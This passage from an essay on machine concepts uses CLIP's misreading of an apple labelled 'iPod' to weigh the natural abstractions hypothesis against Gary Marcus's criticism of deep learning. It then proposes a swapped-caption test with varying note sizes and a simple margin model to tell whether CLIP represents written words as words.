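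The survey mentions John Maxwell's distinction between two versions of the hypothesis. The stricter version claims that there is one definitive set of natural abstractions, and the looser one that there is a limited range of useful abstractions, from which different learners take different selections. If CLIP has merged the word with the thing, the apple counts against the stricter version. It counts much less against the looser one, because "anything to do with iPods" is an easy category to understand, and librarians use similar ones to shelve books by subject.

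Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of deep learning, included the apple among deep learning's "stupid errors" in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). He argued that deep learning recognises patterns but works poorly on cases unlike its training data, and that reliable AI will also need to manipulate symbols by explicit rules. His next example was a network that mistook an overturned bus on a snowy road for a snowplough. Firestone uses an overturned school bus to make nearly the opposite point, that a bizarre mistake needn't reveal a deep difference between machines and humans.

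Marcus's explanation fits the overturned bus better than the labeled apple. Few training pictures show overturned buses, whereas relying on the writing in a picture had worked well for CLIP in training. His broader point is harder to dismiss, because classifying the apple correctly requires representing the word's role in the scene as well as which word it is. An explicit symbolic description would include that role, but CLIP's embedding may not.

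### A test that could decide

The most informative test is probably the one that uses swapped captions with two photographs, one of an apple with a note reading "iPod" and one of an iPod with a note reading "apple". But an encoder could pass it without representing which is the object and which is the written word, if it gave objects more weight than writing and gave the first noun in a caption more weight than the second.

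Changing the size of the note would expose this. In a simplified model, the object contributes an arrow of length 1 to the picture's embedding and the note contributes one of length $r$, which grows with the size of the writing. In the caption, the written word has weight $q$ relative to the object. Let $k$ be the cosine similarity between the arrow for a thing and the arrow for its written name, so that $k = 1$ means the encoder treats them as the same and $k = 0$ means they have nothing in common. If apples and iPods are otherwise unrelated, the right caption beats the wrong one by

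$$
m = 1 + rq - k(r + q)
$$

up to a positive factor that doesn't affect the choice. A general signal that the picture contains writing would add equally to both captions and cancel out. At $k = 1$ the formula becomes $(1-r)(1-q)$, which changes sign when $r$ passes 1. These are the margins for $q = 0.8$:

| Similarity of thing and written name | Small note ($r = 0.5$) | Large note ($r = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
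| $k = 1$ | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| $k = 0.5$ | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| $k = 0$ | 1.40 | 2.60 |

An encoder that treats a word as another example of the thing it names chooses correctly when the note is small and incorrectly when it is large. An encoder that represents the two differently enough chooses correctly in both cases, and a larger note makes the choice easier, as it does for a person reading it. Real embeddings are more complicated than this, but a change from right to wrong as the note grows would be hard to explain if CLIP represented the word as a word.

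Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability, which *Just aware enough* (2026) applies to tests of machine awareness, helps to decide what should count as passing. A model has a capability if it would reliably succeed under appropriate conditions when it "tries", and if its success is not a coincidence. CLIP doesn't try to do anything, but the person running the test can supply captions that call for the distinction. To show reliability, the test would need many objects, words and styles of handwriting. To rule out coincidence, it should also include photographs of an apple beside a real iPod, with matching captions, so that a network can't pass just by detecting that both things are somehow present.

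If CLIP passed at every size of note, the argument that its concepts are foreign would be much weaker, because the network would be representing the label as a label. A failure would be harder to interpret. CLIP is known to handle word order in captions badly, so the text encoder might cause the failure even if the image encoder had recorded everything correctly. Researchers would then have to correct for this, for example with a learned matrix like the one that helped CLIP with rearranged captions, and repeat the test on objects and words not used to train the matrix. If the answers still reversed as the note grew, the best explanation would be that CLIP treats the written name as an instance of the thing it names.

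People should take the same test, some with unlimited time and some with only a glimpse of each picture. With enough time they would surely get nearly everything right. If a glimpse made them choose the wrong caption for large notes too, CLIP's mistake would look more like a human first impression. If they only became less accurate at every size, the reversal would be a difference between CLIP and people that limited time can't explain.
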